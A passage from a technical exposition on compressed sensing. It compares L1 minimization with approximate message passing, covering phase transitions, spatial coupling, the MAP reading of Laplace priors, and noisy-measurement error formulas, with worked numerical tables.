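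If a signal is discrete, for example with every coefficient equal to −1, 0 or +1, its information dimension is zero, so by the theorem the number of measurements can be a vanishing fraction of N. Without noise, a single Gaussian measurement would be enough, because with probability one it gives a different number for each of the 3^N possible codes. Recovering the code from that number would require extreme precision, which is one reason for the Lipschitz condition. Donoho, Javanmard and Montanari (2011), in *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing*, point out that every signal stored on a computer is discrete in this sense. They caution that these results are asymptotic and that the N at which they become accurate probably grows with the number of values a coefficient can take.

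### The Donoho–Tanner threshold as geometry

The codes with L1 norm at most 1 form a polytope with 2N corners, at +1 and −1 on each of the N axes. For N = 3 it is an octahedron. Multiplying by D flattens this polytope into M dimensions.

A code with K nonzeros, scaled so that its L1 norm is 1, lies on a face of the polytope. The face has K corners, one for each nonzero position and its sign. If this face ends up inside the flattened polytope, y is an interior point, so some code with an L1 norm below 1 produces the same y and L1 minimization returns a wrong answer. If the face stays on the surface, no other code with an L1 norm of 1 or less produces y, so L1 minimization returns the true code.

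For example, with N = 3 and M = 2, the shadow of an octahedron can be a hexagon, with all six corners of the octahedron on its outline. L1 minimization then recovers every code with one nonzero entry. The octahedron has 12 edges, one for each choice of two positions and their signs, but only six lie on the hexagon's outline. L1 minimization therefore recovers codes with two nonzero entries for exactly half of the possible patterns.

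Success depends only on the positions and signs of the nonzero values, not on their sizes. For a Gaussian D, permuting the columns or flipping their signs leaves the distribution of D unchanged, so each face with K corners has the same chance of staying on the surface. Donoho and Tanner computed this chance for large N and found that it drops abruptly from one to zero at a critical ratio, now called the Donoho-Tanner threshold. This threshold applies to a typical code. For one D to work for every code with K nonzeros, all the faces must stay on the surface at once, which takes more measurements.

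### The same threshold from state evolution

The polytope calculation sums over the angles of high-dimensional faces. State evolution gives the same curve in a few lines, and the derivation shows why L1 minimization needs extra measurements.

Without measurement noise, the effective noise at each pass is v = E/alpha. Let s(v) be the error of the denoiser on a single coefficient divided by v, that is, the error in units of the noise variance. State evolution then becomes

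    v_{t+1} = v_t × s(v_t) / alpha

The noise shrinks on a given pass if s(v) is below alpha. AMP recovers the signal if s(v) is below alpha for every v between zero and the starting value rho/alpha.

For soft thresholding, let the threshold be tau noise standard deviations. A coefficient x has size |x|/sqrt(v) in noise units, and the risk of soft thresholding increases with that size. As v falls, each nonzero coefficient grows in noise units, so s(v) rises. Its limit at v = 0 is the worst-case risk M(rho, tau) from the scalar problem, where all the nonzero values are infinitely large. The noise therefore shrinks all the way to zero if alpha exceeds M(rho, tau). The best choice of tau gives

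    alpha_L1(rho) = minimum over tau of M(rho, tau)

Every signal eventually reaches this worst case, because in the last passes all its nonzero coefficients are very large compared with the remaining noise. This is the algebraic reason the L1 curve does not depend on how the nonzero values are distributed.

The minimum has a simpler form. Multiplying the condition for the best tau by tau and substituting the result into M cancels most of the terms, which leaves

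    alpha_L1 = rho + 2 (1 − rho) Phi(−tau)

At rho = 0.1 the best tau is 1.140, with Phi(−tau) = 0.127, and the formula gives 0.329. At rho = 0.4 the best tau is 0.549, with Phi(−tau) = 0.2915, and the formula gives 0.750. The formula's second term is the fraction of coefficients that are zero but whose readings exceed the threshold. In the running example at the critical ratio, the readings of 100 true nonzeros and 229 false ones exceed the threshold, and the total equals the number of measurements, 329. L1 minimization therefore needs more than two measurements for false nonzeros here for each one it needs for the signal.

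The argument relies on state evolution and on a theorem that soft-thresholding AMP gives the same answer as the LASSO in large systems. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari proved more generally that, for any family of denoisers to which state evolution applies, the critical measurement ratio is the worst-case risk under the best tuning. They confirmed this in simulations for signals with other kinds of structure, such as monotone sequences and sequences with few jumps.

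### Where AMP gets stuck

The posterior mean behaves differently as the noise falls. The table gives s(v) for a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal of density 0.4, with the noise decreasing from top to bottom, as it does during a run. The soft threshold is 0.549 noise standard deviations.

| Effective noise v | s(v), posterior mean | s(v), soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.438 | 0.546 |
| 0.2 | 0.531 | 0.594 |
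| 0.1 | 0.578 | 0.634 |
| 0.05 | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 0.01 | 0.549 | 0.711 |
| 0.001 | 0.478 | 0.738 |
| Limit at 0 | 0.400 | 0.750 |

For soft thresholding, s(v) is largest at v = 0. For the posterior mean, s(v) rises to a peak of 0.589 near v = 0.055 and then falls to 0.4. As the noise shrinks, the posterior mean's error approaches rho × v, as in the scalar problem, so s approaches rho. At the peak, the noise standard deviation is about 0.23, and many nonzero coefficients are close enough to that size to be hard to distinguish from zeros.

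The AMP threshold is the height of the peak:

    alpha_AMP = maximum over v of mmse(v)/v

The information-theoretic threshold is the limit of the same ratio as v goes to 0. Wu and Verdú call this limit the MMSE dimension, and for mixtures of a discrete and a continuous part it equals the information dimension. The hard region exists because the ratio's peak is higher than this limit.

A run between the two, at rho = 0.4 and alpha = 0.5, starts with an effective noise of 0.8, which falls as long as s(v) is below 0.5. At v = 0.262, s(v) reaches 0.5 and the run stops with an error of 0.13 per coefficient, down from 0.4 at the start. If the noise were below about 0.002, s(v) would again be under 0.5 and the error would drop to zero, but the algorithm cannot reach that level.

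The free entropy shows the same behavior when plotted against the error E. In the hard region it has two peaks, an infinitely high one at E = 0, where the leftover spikes are, and a finite one at E = 0.13 in this example. AMP starts from a large error and climbs, so it reaches the finite peak first and stays there. Krzakala and colleagues compare this to a liquid that stays liquid below its freezing point because nothing starts the growth of a crystal, even though the crystal is more stable. If alpha is above alpha_AMP, the finite peak is absent and AMP reaches the true code.

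This kind of transition is discontinuous. Just below alpha = 0.589, the second peak appears at v = 0.055, so the final error of AMP jumps from zero to about 0.03. Just above this threshold, AMP still succeeds but takes many passes to get past the peak of s(v). At alpha = 0.6, the noise there falls by only about 2 percent per pass, and the number of passes diverges as alpha decreases toward the threshold.

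The L1 transition is continuous. Since s(v) for soft thresholding is largest at v = 0, the value of v at which a run stops rises gradually from zero as alpha drops below 0.75. With the threshold in the table, a run at alpha = 0.738 stops at v = 0.001, with an error below 0.001. By alpha = 0.6, the L1 solution has an error of about 0.07 per coefficient, while AMP still recovers the signal exactly. Krzakala and colleagues also compared the two methods below alpha = 0.59, where both fail, and found that AMP always had the smaller error.

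They tested the prediction on signals with N = 15,000 and density 0.4, at four measurement ratios. The error levelled off at a positive value at the two ratios below 0.59 and went to zero at the two above it. The measured errors followed the state evolution curve at each iteration, with small deviations due to the finite size. Matrices with Gaussian entries gave nearly the same results as matrices whose entries were plus or minus a constant.

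### Signals that are harder or easier for AMP

Since alpha_AMP is the maximum of mmse(v)/v, it depends on the whole distribution of the nonzero values. At density 0.1, it is 0.208 if they are Gaussian and, by numerical integration, about 0.297 if they are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The ±1 signal has information dimension zero, so in principle it needs far fewer measurements than the Gaussian signal, yet AMP needs over 40 percent more. Unlike the ±1 signal, whose nonzeros all have the same size, the Gaussian signal has some large coefficients that AMP identifies early, and removing their interference helps it find the others.

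Krzakala and colleagues computed the AMP curve for several other distributions. For nonzero values clustered around +1 and −1, with variance 0.1 in each cluster, the hard region disappears at densities above about 0.8, and AMP succeeds down to alpha = rho. L1 minimization has the same threshold for all of these signals.

Most of the advantage of AMP over L1 minimization at moderate densities comes from knowing this distribution. The worst-case formula also covers AMP with the best possible rule from the scalar comparison, which must work for all distributions of the nonzero values. At density 0.1, this rule therefore needs a measurement ratio of 0.3025, equal to the risk that Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari computed for it. That is 8 percent less than L1 minimization needs, and the signal with values +1 and −1 is almost as hard as the worst case. Knowing that the nonzeros are Gaussian lowers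 the requirement by another 31 percent.

### Closing the hard region with spatially coupled matrices

Krzakala and colleagues built measurement matrices that seed AMP, much as a seed crystal can start growth in a cooled liquid. The technique, called spatial coupling, comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Kudekar and Pfister had already tried it in compressed sensing and improved on ordinary matrices, but their algorithm did not use the signal's distribution and did not reach the limit.

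In an ordinary random matrix, every measurement involves every coefficient equally, so no part of the signal can be recovered before the rest. A spatially coupled matrix divides the coefficients and the measurements into blocks. Most of its large entries lie near the diagonal, so each block of measurements mainly involves a few neighbouring blocks of coefficients. The first block of coefficients, called the seed, gets more measurements than the others, enough that its own ratio of measurements to coefficients exceeds alpha_AMP.

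AMP recovers the seed in the usual way. The errors in the seed then no longer interfere with the measurements that the seed shares with the next block. This lowers the effective noise there, carries that block past the peak of s(v), and lets AMP recover it too. Recovery then spreads from block to block. If the signal has L blocks, the average measurement ratio is

    alpha = [alpha_seed + (L − 1) × alpha_bulk] / L

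The cost of the seed becomes negligible as L grows.

One experiment used a signal with 40,000 coefficients and density 0.4, divided into ten blocks. The seed had a measurement ratio of 0.68 and the other blocks 0.48, which averages to 0.50. AMP recovered the whole signal, whereas with an ordinary matrix it stalls at this ratio with the error of 0.13 computed above. The number of passes grows in proportion to L when blocks are coupled only to their near neighbours, but only logarithmically in L when each block of measurements also involves all the earlier blocks of coefficients.

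Donoho, Javanmard and Montanari proved that, for suitable spatially coupled Gaussian matrices, the mean squared error of AMP goes to zero whenever alpha exceeds the information dimension of the signal. For a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal with K nonzeros, K + o(N) measurements are therefore enough. Their proof constructs a function that AMP lowers until it reaches the minimum, which lies at the true code if alpha is above this limit.

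Their theorem is asymptotic and shows that the error per coefficient vanishes, which is slightly weaker than showing that every coefficient is exactly right. It also assumes the algorithm is given the signal's distribution. They argue that a good approximation is enough, because a mismatch acts roughly like additional measurement noise.

L1 minimization gets nothing from the same matrices. Krzakala and colleagues tuned the coupling strengths for L1 minimization, with 20 blocks, and compared the highest density each method recovers at the same measurement ratio:

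| Measurement ratio | AMP, coupled matrix | L1, coupled matrix | L1, ordinary matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.130 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 0.227 | 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| 0.426 | 0.4 | 0.145 | 0.150 |
| 0.816 | 0.8 | 0.476 | 0.481 |

The coupled matrices make L1 minimization slightly worse. In the hard region, AMP with the posterior mean fails because it stops at a poor solution when a better one exists, and a seed can lead it to the better one. For L1 minimization, s(v) has no interior peak, so soft-thresholding AMP already converges to the code with the smallest L1 norm. Below the Donoho–Tanner threshold that code is the wrong one, so changing the algorithm's path does not help.

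The seed also requires the ability to choose the matrix. An engineer designing a scanner may be able to do that, but in dictionary learning the dictionary is already fixed by the process that produced the data, so the hard region remains.

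## A Laplace-distributed signal: is L1 a maximum a posteriori estimate?

L1 minimization recovers a sparse code whatever the sizes of its nonzero entries, so it seems to need no model of the signal. L1 methods do badly on signals whose coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. Textbooks and papers often describe the L1-penalized estimate as the MAP estimate for such signals, but this description doesn't explain why the penalty works.

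### The algebra behind the Laplace reading

The Laplace density with rate a is

    prior(x) = (a/2) exp(−a |x|)

It has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. With Gaussian noise of variance Delta, minus the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

    ||y − D x||² / (2 Delta) + a × [|x_1| + ... + |x_N|]

Multiplying by Delta does not move the minimum and turns this into the LASSO objective with

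    lambda = a × Delta

So the most probable code under a Laplace prior is the LASSO solution, which becomes the L1 minimization solution as the noise vanishes. *Denoising* (2024), a review, gives soft thresholding as its example of a MAP denoiser. *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) traces the interpretation to Tibshirani's 1996 LASSO paper. In the scalar example, where v = 0.04, a soft threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a = 7.5, which means the signal's coefficients have an average size of 0.13.

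The L1 penalty follows from assuming a Laplace signal and Gaussian noise and choosing to report the single most probable code. People often reverse this derivation and conclude that anyone who uses the L1 penalty is assuming a Laplace signal, or that the penalty suits such signals best. Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, call this the "reverse reading" and consider it a myth.

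### Every posterior mean is also a penalized estimate

Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, showed that a penalty does not identify a prior. Under Gaussian noise, the posterior mean for any prior also solves a penalized least-squares problem, but the penalty is generally different from the one used in MAP estimation with the same prior.

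For a single coefficient the construction takes a few lines. The posterior mean m(r) increases strictly with the reading r, so each estimate x comes from exactly one reading, which we can write r(x). We want a penalty for which

    (1/2) (r − x)² + pen(x)

has its minimum at x = m(r). Setting the derivative to zero gives

    pen'(x) = r(x) − x

and this defines the penalty up to a constant. There are no false minima, because the derivative of the whole objective at any x is r(x) − r, which is negative below m(r) and positive above it. In terms of the density p of the readings, the result is

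    pen(m(r)) = −(1/2) (r − m(r))² − v ln p(r) + constant

For a Gaussian signal with variance one, m(r) = r/(1 + v), so pen'(x) = v x and pen(x) = v x²/2. The MAP recipe gives the same penalty, but only in the Gaussian case.

For the Bernoulli–Gaussian prior they disagree. With rho = 0.1 and v = 0.04, as in the earlier worked example, the slope of the implied penalty is:

| Reading r | Posterior mean x | Slope of the penalty at x |
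|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| 0.3 | 0.017 | 0.283 |
| 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.364 |
| 0.6 | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| 0.8 | 0.753 | 0.047 |
| 1.0 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| 2.0 | 1.923 | 0.077 |

The implied penalty starts flat, becomes steeper than the L1 penalty (slope 0.3 in that example) for small values, and then almost levels off, so it avoids shrinking large coefficients.

The reverse reading of this penalty would give the signal a density proportional to exp(−pen(x)/v). This density has a tall, narrow peak at zero and falls to about 1.3 percent of its peak height at x = 0.961. It is continuous, so a signal drawn from it would contain no exact zeros, whereas 90 percent of the true coefficients are zero.

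The penalty in the table is not convex, since its slope decreases between x = 0.09 and x = 0.96. Gribonval and Machart proved that, when D is square and invertible, the penalty is convex exactly when the density of the observations is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave. They note that some Bernoulli–Gaussian priors satisfy this condition. By the formulas here, a prior with density 0.1 does so only when the noise variance is above roughly 1.1, so the noise has to be larger than the typical nonzero coefficient. *Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for Plug-and-Play Methods With MMSE Denoisers* (2025) shows that adding ||x||²/2 to the penalty (in units where the noise variance is one) always makes it convex. In the scalar case this is immediate, because the sum has slope r(x), which increases with x.

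### Fewer measurements than coefficients, and other kinds of noise

Gribonval's original result covers denoising, where D is the identity. Gribonval and Machart extended it to any full-rank D and to correlated Gaussian noise. They first transform the measurements to make the noise independent with equal variances, then rotate the coordinates so that only the first M of the N rotated coordinates affect the data. The denoising construction applies to those M coordinates. The posterior mean determines the other N − M from the first M, and the rest of the penalty can be any function that is zero at those values and positive elsewhere.

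With fewer measurements than coefficients, infinitely many penalties reproduce the same posterior mean. This is because the posterior mean traces out an M-dimensional surface in N-dimensional space as y varies, and the data do not constrain how the penalty rises away from that surface.

This doesn't provide an algorithm, because the penalty depends on D, the noise and the prior, and writing it down requires already having the posterior mean. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018) state in *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* that their results of this kind establish only that a penalty exists.

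Their paper also shows that an estimator with a squared misfit term can be optimal for noise that isn't Gaussian. For a single number with additive noise, they prove that the posterior mean solves a penalized least-squares problem for every prior if and only if the noise density is log-concave, as it is for Laplace noise. The proof uses the fact that a scalar estimator solves some problem of this form exactly when it never decreases as the measurement increases. Under heavy-tailed noise the posterior mean can decrease, because a very large measurement may be better explained as an outlier. The condition is much stricter in several dimensions, where the only additive noise that works for every prior is independent Gaussian noise of equal variance.

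One of their examples has a Laplace signal of rate 1 in Laplace noise whose scale is c times that of the signal. The MAP estimate minimizes

    |y − x| + c |x|

The MAP estimate is x = y, the unchanged reading, when c is below 1, and x = 0 for every reading when c is above 1. The posterior mean is a smooth function of the reading and shrinks it by an intermediate amount. Both estimators use the correct prior and noise model here.

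### Why no prior has the L1 estimate as its posterior mean

Since every posterior mean is a penalized estimate, one might hope that the L1 estimate is the posterior mean for some prior, even if not for the Laplace prior. It isn't. To see why, write the posterior for a single reading as

    p(x | r) ∝ prior(x) × exp(−x²/(2v)) × exp(r x / v)

The reading appears only in the last factor. Differentiating the average of x with respect to r therefore gives

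    dm/dr = ( Avg[x² | r] − m(r)² ) / v = Var(x | r) / v

The posterior variance is positive unless x is a constant known in advance, so the posterior mean rises with the reading r. In the worked example, its slope at r = 0 is about 0.02, whereas soft thresholding has slope exactly zero between −theta and theta.

The posterior mean cannot have soft thresholding's kinks at plus and minus theta either. It depends on r through p(r), and p(r) has derivatives of every order because it is the prior blurred by a Gaussian. According to *Convergent Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Annealed Noise Levels* (2026), the posterior mean is also real analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. An analytic function that is constant on any interval is constant everywhere, so the flat stretch of soft thresholding between minus theta and theta is enough to show that it is not the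 posterior mean.

With fewer measurements than coefficients, the same conclusion follows from another part of Gribonval and Machart's theorem, which states that two different measurement vectors never have the same posterior mean, provided the prior does not confine the signal to a lower-dimensional plane. The LASSO lacks this property because it returns the all-zero code for every y whose inner products with the columns of D are all at most lambda in absolute value.

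Gribonval (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” and “priors” without prejudice?*, concludes that any scheme with a sparsity-inducing penalty is suboptimal in squared error. The argument does not quantify the loss. In the worked example, the best soft threshold had an error 36 percent above the minimum, but the loss is zero for noiseless measurements above the Donoho–Tanner threshold.

### Trying L1 on Laplace data

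When the signal really is Laplace, the posterior mean and the MAP estimate have a simple relation. The derivative of the posterior density integrates to zero, so the average of (r − x)/v − a × sign(x) under the posterior is zero. With lambda = a v, this gives

    m(r) = r − lambda × [ P(x > 0 | r) − P(x < 0 | r) ]

The posterior mean subtracts a fraction of lambda proportional to how certain the sign of x is, while soft thresholding subtracts all of lambda from any reading above the threshold, as if the sign were certain.

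Take a Laplace signal with variance one, so that a = 1.414, and noise of variance one. Numerical integration gives these average squared errors:

| Estimator | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.479 |
| Half the reading | 0.500 |
| Soft thresholding, best threshold (0.96) | 0.527 |
| Soft thresholding, MAP threshold (1.414) | 0.575 |

For a Gaussian signal of the same variance, the MAP estimate and the posterior mean both equal half the observed value. Halving the observed value beats soft thresholding, even with the best threshold, on data that match the Laplace prior exactly.

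The MAP threshold is too high at every noise level. The best threshold satisfies theta = v × h(theta), where h(theta) is the density of |r| at theta divided by the probability that |r| exceeds theta. For the Laplace signal itself, this ratio is a at every point. Adding noise lowers the ratio below a, so the best threshold is always smaller than the MAP threshold, a × v.

These numbers apply to the running example with 500 measurements of 1,000 coefficients. The minimum-norm least-squares solution has an expected error of 1 − alpha per unit of signal variance, which is 0.5. By the decoupling formula, the effective noise is 0.5/0.5 = 1, the value used in the table. Soft thresholding has an error above 0.5 at that noise level, so state evolution predicts that L1 minimization also ends with an error above 0.5. With a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal of density 0.1 and the same number of measurements,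 the error of L1 minimization is zero.

Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, explain the failure by looking at what Laplace samples look like. A vector is compressible if a few of its entries hold nearly all of its energy, meaning its sum of squares. They show that for a long Laplace vector, the fraction kappa of largest entries leaves out a share of the energy equal to

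    1 − kappa × [ 1 + ln(1/kappa) + (1/2) (ln(1/kappa))² ]

Of 1,000 Laplace-distributed coefficients, the largest 100 hold about 60 percent of the energy, and the largest 650 or so hold 99 percent. A Bernoulli–Gaussian signal with 100 nonzeros has all its energy in those 100 coefficients. The Laplace density's peak at zero produces many small coefficients, but they are not small enough to ignore, and its exponential tails produce too few large ones.

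They then compared least squares with an "oracle" that knows the positions of the k largest coefficients and estimates only those. The oracle's relative error is the energy it leaves out divided by 1 − k/M. Keeping more coefficients leaves out less energy but makes the fit less stable. At alpha = 0.5, the oracle does best with about 340 of 1,000 coefficients, and its error is still 0.30. When alpha is below about 0.15, the oracle does worse than least squares, which uses no information about sparsity.

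Gribonval, Cevher and Davies tested L1 minimization, without an oracle, on 5,000 random Laplace signals of length 256. It beat least squares only when alpha was above roughly 0.65. Later papers, including Gribonval and Machart's, state that any sparse method loses to least squares when alpha is below 0.15. But the theorem concerns the oracle, which Gribonval, Cevher and Davies describe only as a likely upper limit on the performance of most sparse estimators.

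The standard guarantee for L1 minimization doesn't help either. It bounds the error by a constant times the L1 norm of the signal outside its k largest entries. The constant is at least 2 and becomes infinite once k exceeds about 0.18 N. For a Laplace signal, more than half of the L1 norm lies outside the largest 18 percent of entries, so the bound exceeds the signal's L1 norm, and the all-zero estimate also satisfies it.

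No method can recover a Laplace signal exactly below alpha = 1, because its information dimension is 1. L1 minimization recovers Bernoulli–Gaussian signals exactly above the Donoho–Tanner threshold, but the Laplace density describes them poorly, so this success cannot come from the Laplace prior being right.

### Tails matter more than the peak

Gribonval, Cevher and Davies attribute the practical success of the L1 penalty to the corner of |x| at zero, which makes exact zeros likely in the solution, and to the signals being compressible. For signals with independent entries from a continuous distribution, compressibility depends mainly on the tails. If the fourth moment is finite, there is a measurement ratio below which least squares has lower error than the oracle. This result applies to every density proportional to exp(−|x|^tau), including those with tau far below 1, which have a sharper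 peak than the Laplace density.

If the variance is infinite, by contrast, the relative error of L1 minimization goes to zero as N grows, at any fixed measurement ratio. This is the case for densities proportional to (1 + |x|)^(−s) with s between 1 and 3. However, a few enormous entries account for most of the energy in such signals, so a small relative error is little evidence that the other entries are recovered accurately.

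Natural images might belong to either class. The same paper sorts by size the wavelet coefficients of patches sampled from a standard image collection. An infinite-variance density with s = 2.69 fitted the sorted sizes well. So did exp(−|x|^0.7) for patches of 8 by 8 pixels, but that fit worsened quickly at higher resolutions. The paper cautions that both models assume independent coefficients, and that image coefficients are certainly not independent.

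### Where the Laplace prior is useful

The Laplace reading is useful in practice because it makes the penalty weight a parameter that one can estimate. Park and Casella (2008) built the Bayesian LASSO on this idea. They use the fact that a Laplace variable is a Gaussian variable whose variance follows an exponential distribution. Given the variances, the posterior of the code is Gaussian, so one can sample from the full posterior by alternately drawing codes and variances. They choose the rate a by marginal maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable after averaging over all codes.

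Marginal maximum likelihood can work even when the prior is wrong. For the Bernoulli–Gaussian example with v = 0.04, applying it to a large number of readings gives a rate of about 5.4, and so a soft threshold of about 0.22. The squared error is 0.0113, against 0.0109 for the best soft threshold. The theory doesn't guarantee such a close match, and on the true Laplace data above the same procedure gives the threshold of 1.414, which is nearly 50 percent too high. Fitting a Laplace density directly to the true coefficients in the Bernoulli–Gaussian example also gives a poor threshold of 0.50, from a rate of 12.5, with an error of 0.0197.

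The full Laplace posterior is much less useful than its mode. Its samples contain no zeros, so the Bayesian LASSO does not select variables. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) calls the LASSO "essentially non-Bayesian" because the posterior distribution behind it is "a useless object". The evidence is a lower bound, which *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) restates for N separate readings with noise variance one and a Laplace prior with rate a. If the true signal is zero everywhere, the posterior spreads over codes whose squared distance from the truth is at least of order N/a², while the best achievable order is log N. For N = 1,000 and a = 3.7, a typical choice for the LASSO, these are about 73 and 7, ignoring constants. The LASSO estimate, which is the posterior mode, still attains the best possible order of error over sparse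 signals when the rate is of order sqrt(log N), as *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) explains. A rate large enough to concentrate the posterior near zero would shrink the real nonzero coefficients too much.

MAP estimation also has a more principled defence. The usual complaint is that a MAP estimate minimizes no sensible expected cost. *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors* (2014) answers it for a class of priors that includes the Laplace. For the L1 penalty, the cost that the MAP estimate minimizes on average works out to

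    (1/2) ||D (x − x̂)||² + 2 lambda × [ sum of |x̂_i| over estimates with the wrong sign ]

where x̂ is the estimate and x the true code. One can check this for a single coefficient. Minimizing the expected cost over positive x̂ gives m(r) − 2 lambda P(x < 0 | r), and inserting the formula for m(r) above leaves r − lambda, which is soft thresholding. So for a Laplace signal the L1 estimate is optimal for someone who measures error through the dictionary and pays extra for wrong signs.

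Gribonval and Nikolova object that this cost contains D and lambda, so the definition of a good estimate changes with the measuring device and the noise level. They would rather choose the goal first and derive the penalty from it.

The posterior mean is not always the right answer. In phase unwrapping, where the unknown matters only up to multiples of 2 pi, the posterior has many equally good modes. Any one of them is a usable answer, but their average usually is not. The same difficulty arises with an unknown dictionary, because the data never determine the signs of its columns. Under a symmetric prior, the plain posterior mean of every dictionary entry is therefore zero.

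## Noisy measurements: the best convex penalty against Bayes-optimal estimation

When the measurements contain noise, no estimator recovers the code exactly, so we compare mean squared errors. The L1 penalty still does worse than the posterior mean. In the running example with moderate noise, replacing L1 with the best convex penalty that treats each coefficient separately lowers the error by less than one percent, while using the posterior mean lowers it by about 40 percent.

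### Two fixed-point equations

Decoupling works as before. Each coefficient behaves like a single reading with noise variance v = (Delta + E)/alpha, which we can rearrange to E = alpha v − Delta. The two estimators then satisfy

    LASSO:            alpha v − Delta = R(v, kappa)
    Posterior mean:   alpha v − Delta = mmse(v)

where R(v, kappa) is the error of soft thresholding on one coefficient, with the threshold at kappa noise standard deviations. On a graph against v, the left-hand side is the same straight line in both cases, and the error is the height at which the line meets the curve.

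The right-hand sides are easy to compute. With theta = kappa × sqrt(v), a standard identity for Gaussian noise gives

    R(v, kappa) = v − 2v × Probability(|r| ≤ theta) + Avg[ min(r², theta²) ]

which involves only the distribution of the readings r. For the Bernoulli–Gaussian prior, Krzakala and colleagues reduce the posterior-mean error to a single integral over a standard Gaussian G:

    mmse(v) = rho − rho²/(1 + v) × Avg[ G² / (rho + (1 − rho) sqrt((1 + v)/v) exp(−G²/(2v))) ]

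The LASSO equation can be solved by fixing kappa, starting from v = (Delta + rho)/alpha and substituting repeatedly. The iteration converges to a unique solution if kappa is above a minimum value, about 0.4 at alpha = 0.5. Below this minimum, the noise that soft thresholding lets through on the zero coefficients alone exceeds alpha × v, so the effective noise grows on every pass once it is large. One then varies kappa to find the smallest error and computes the corresponding penalty weight from lambda = theta × (alpha − b), where b is the fraction of readings above the threshold.

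The posterior-mean equation has no tuning parameter, but it can have several solutions. AMP converges to the solution with the largest v, while the Bayes-optimal error corresponds to the one that minimizes the replica formula i(E).

For the running example, take Delta = 0.012. The signal contributes a variance of 0.1 to each measurement, so the noise is about an eighth of that. Solving numerically gives:

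| Estimator | Effective noise v | Error per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.040 | 0.0081 |
| LASSO, best threshold (0.293, lambda = 0.072) | 0.051 | 0.0136 |

The LASSO error is about 70 percent larger than the Bayes-optimal error. In the scalar problem with v = 0.04, the best soft threshold was only 36 percent worse than the posterior mean. The gap widens because errors in the other coefficients act as noise, so a worse denoiser also receives noisier readings.

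The LASSO error is never smaller than the posterior-mean error. At every v, the error of soft thresholding is at least mmse(v), because the posterior mean is optimal for a single reading. To the right of the LASSO solution, the line E = alpha v − Delta lies above the soft-thresholding curve, and so above the mmse curve. Every solution of the posterior-mean equation is therefore at or to the left of the LASSO solution, and its error is no larger because E increases with v along the line.

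### The status of the LASSO formula

*The LASSO risk for gaussian matrices* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) proved the LASSO equation for matrices with independent Gaussian entries. Earlier derivations relied on the replica method. The proof shows that soft-thresholding AMP converges to the LASSO solution when N goes to infinity first and the number of iterations second. The paper scales the columns of D to length one, so its noise variance corresponds to Delta/alpha here.

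For large N, the pairs of estimated and true coefficients have the same joint distribution as soft(x + sqrt(v) G; theta) and x, so the same v and theta also determine smooth measures of error other than squared error. The theorem treats the signal and the noise as fixed vectors and depends only on their limiting histograms, so the noise does not have to be Gaussian. In simulations the formula was accurate with only a few hundred variables, and Bayati and Montanari describe their tests on gene expression data and hospital records as encouraging.

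Real dictionaries have correlated columns. *LASSO risk and phase transition under dependence* (2021) establishes state evolution for Gaussian matrices with dependent entries and derives the LASSO error from it, with and without noise. The resulting equations agree with an earlier replica prediction by Javanmard and Montanari.

### Noise shrinks the hard region

Noise makes AMP's task harder, but it also brings AMP closer to the best possible error. Dividing the posterior-mean equation by v gives

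    alpha = mmse(v)/v + Delta/v

so a fixed point at effective noise v exists only at this one measurement ratio. The table evaluates the right-hand side for density 0.4.

| Effective noise v | Delta = 0 | Delta = 0.0001 | Delta = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.536 |
| 0.1 | 0.578 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| 0.05 | 0.589 | 0.591 | 0.609 |
| 0.02 | 0.572 | 0.577 | 0.622 |
| 0.01 | 0.549 | 0.559 | 0.649 |
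| 0.003 | 0.509 | 0.542 | 0.842 |
| 0.001 | 0.478 | 0.578 | 1.478 |

In the column for Delta = 0.0001, the values rise to 0.591, fall to 0.542 and rise again. Any alpha between 0.542 and 0.591 therefore has three fixed points. In the last column, the values only rise, so each alpha has one fixed point and AMP reaches the Bayes-optimal error.

When there are several fixed points, which one is Bayes-optimal changes at a critical ratio that Krzakala and colleagues call alpha_c. Setting the replica formula equal at the two competing fixed points gives an equal-area rule. If the values in a column are plotted against ln v, the horizontal line at alpha_c cuts off equal areas above and below. For Delta = 0.0001, alpha_c is about 0.566, and the hard region runs from there to 0.591. Without noise, it runs from 0.40 to 0.589. AMP can be far from optimal in the hard region. At alpha = 0.58, its error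 is about 0.057 per coefficient, while the Bayes-optimal error is about 0.0005.

Krzakala and colleagues found that as the noise grows, sharp transitions occur over a smaller range of densities. For the Bernoulli–Gaussian signal, none remain above a noise variance of about 0.00078. This corresponds to a noise standard deviation of 0.028, or about 3% of the size of a typical nonzero coefficient. The running example, with Delta = 0.012, is well outside the hard region.

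Spatially coupled matrices also help when measurements are noisy, but only if the measurement ratio is between alpha_c and the upper edge of the hard region. Krzakala and colleagues tested a signal of 100 blocks, with a measurement ratio of 0.5 outside the seed. At a noise standard deviation of 0.001, recovery spread from block to block and the final error was on the order of the noise variance. At 0.01, recovery stopped near the seed because 0.5 was below alpha_c at that noise level, and no method could have done better.

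### The bound for convex penalties

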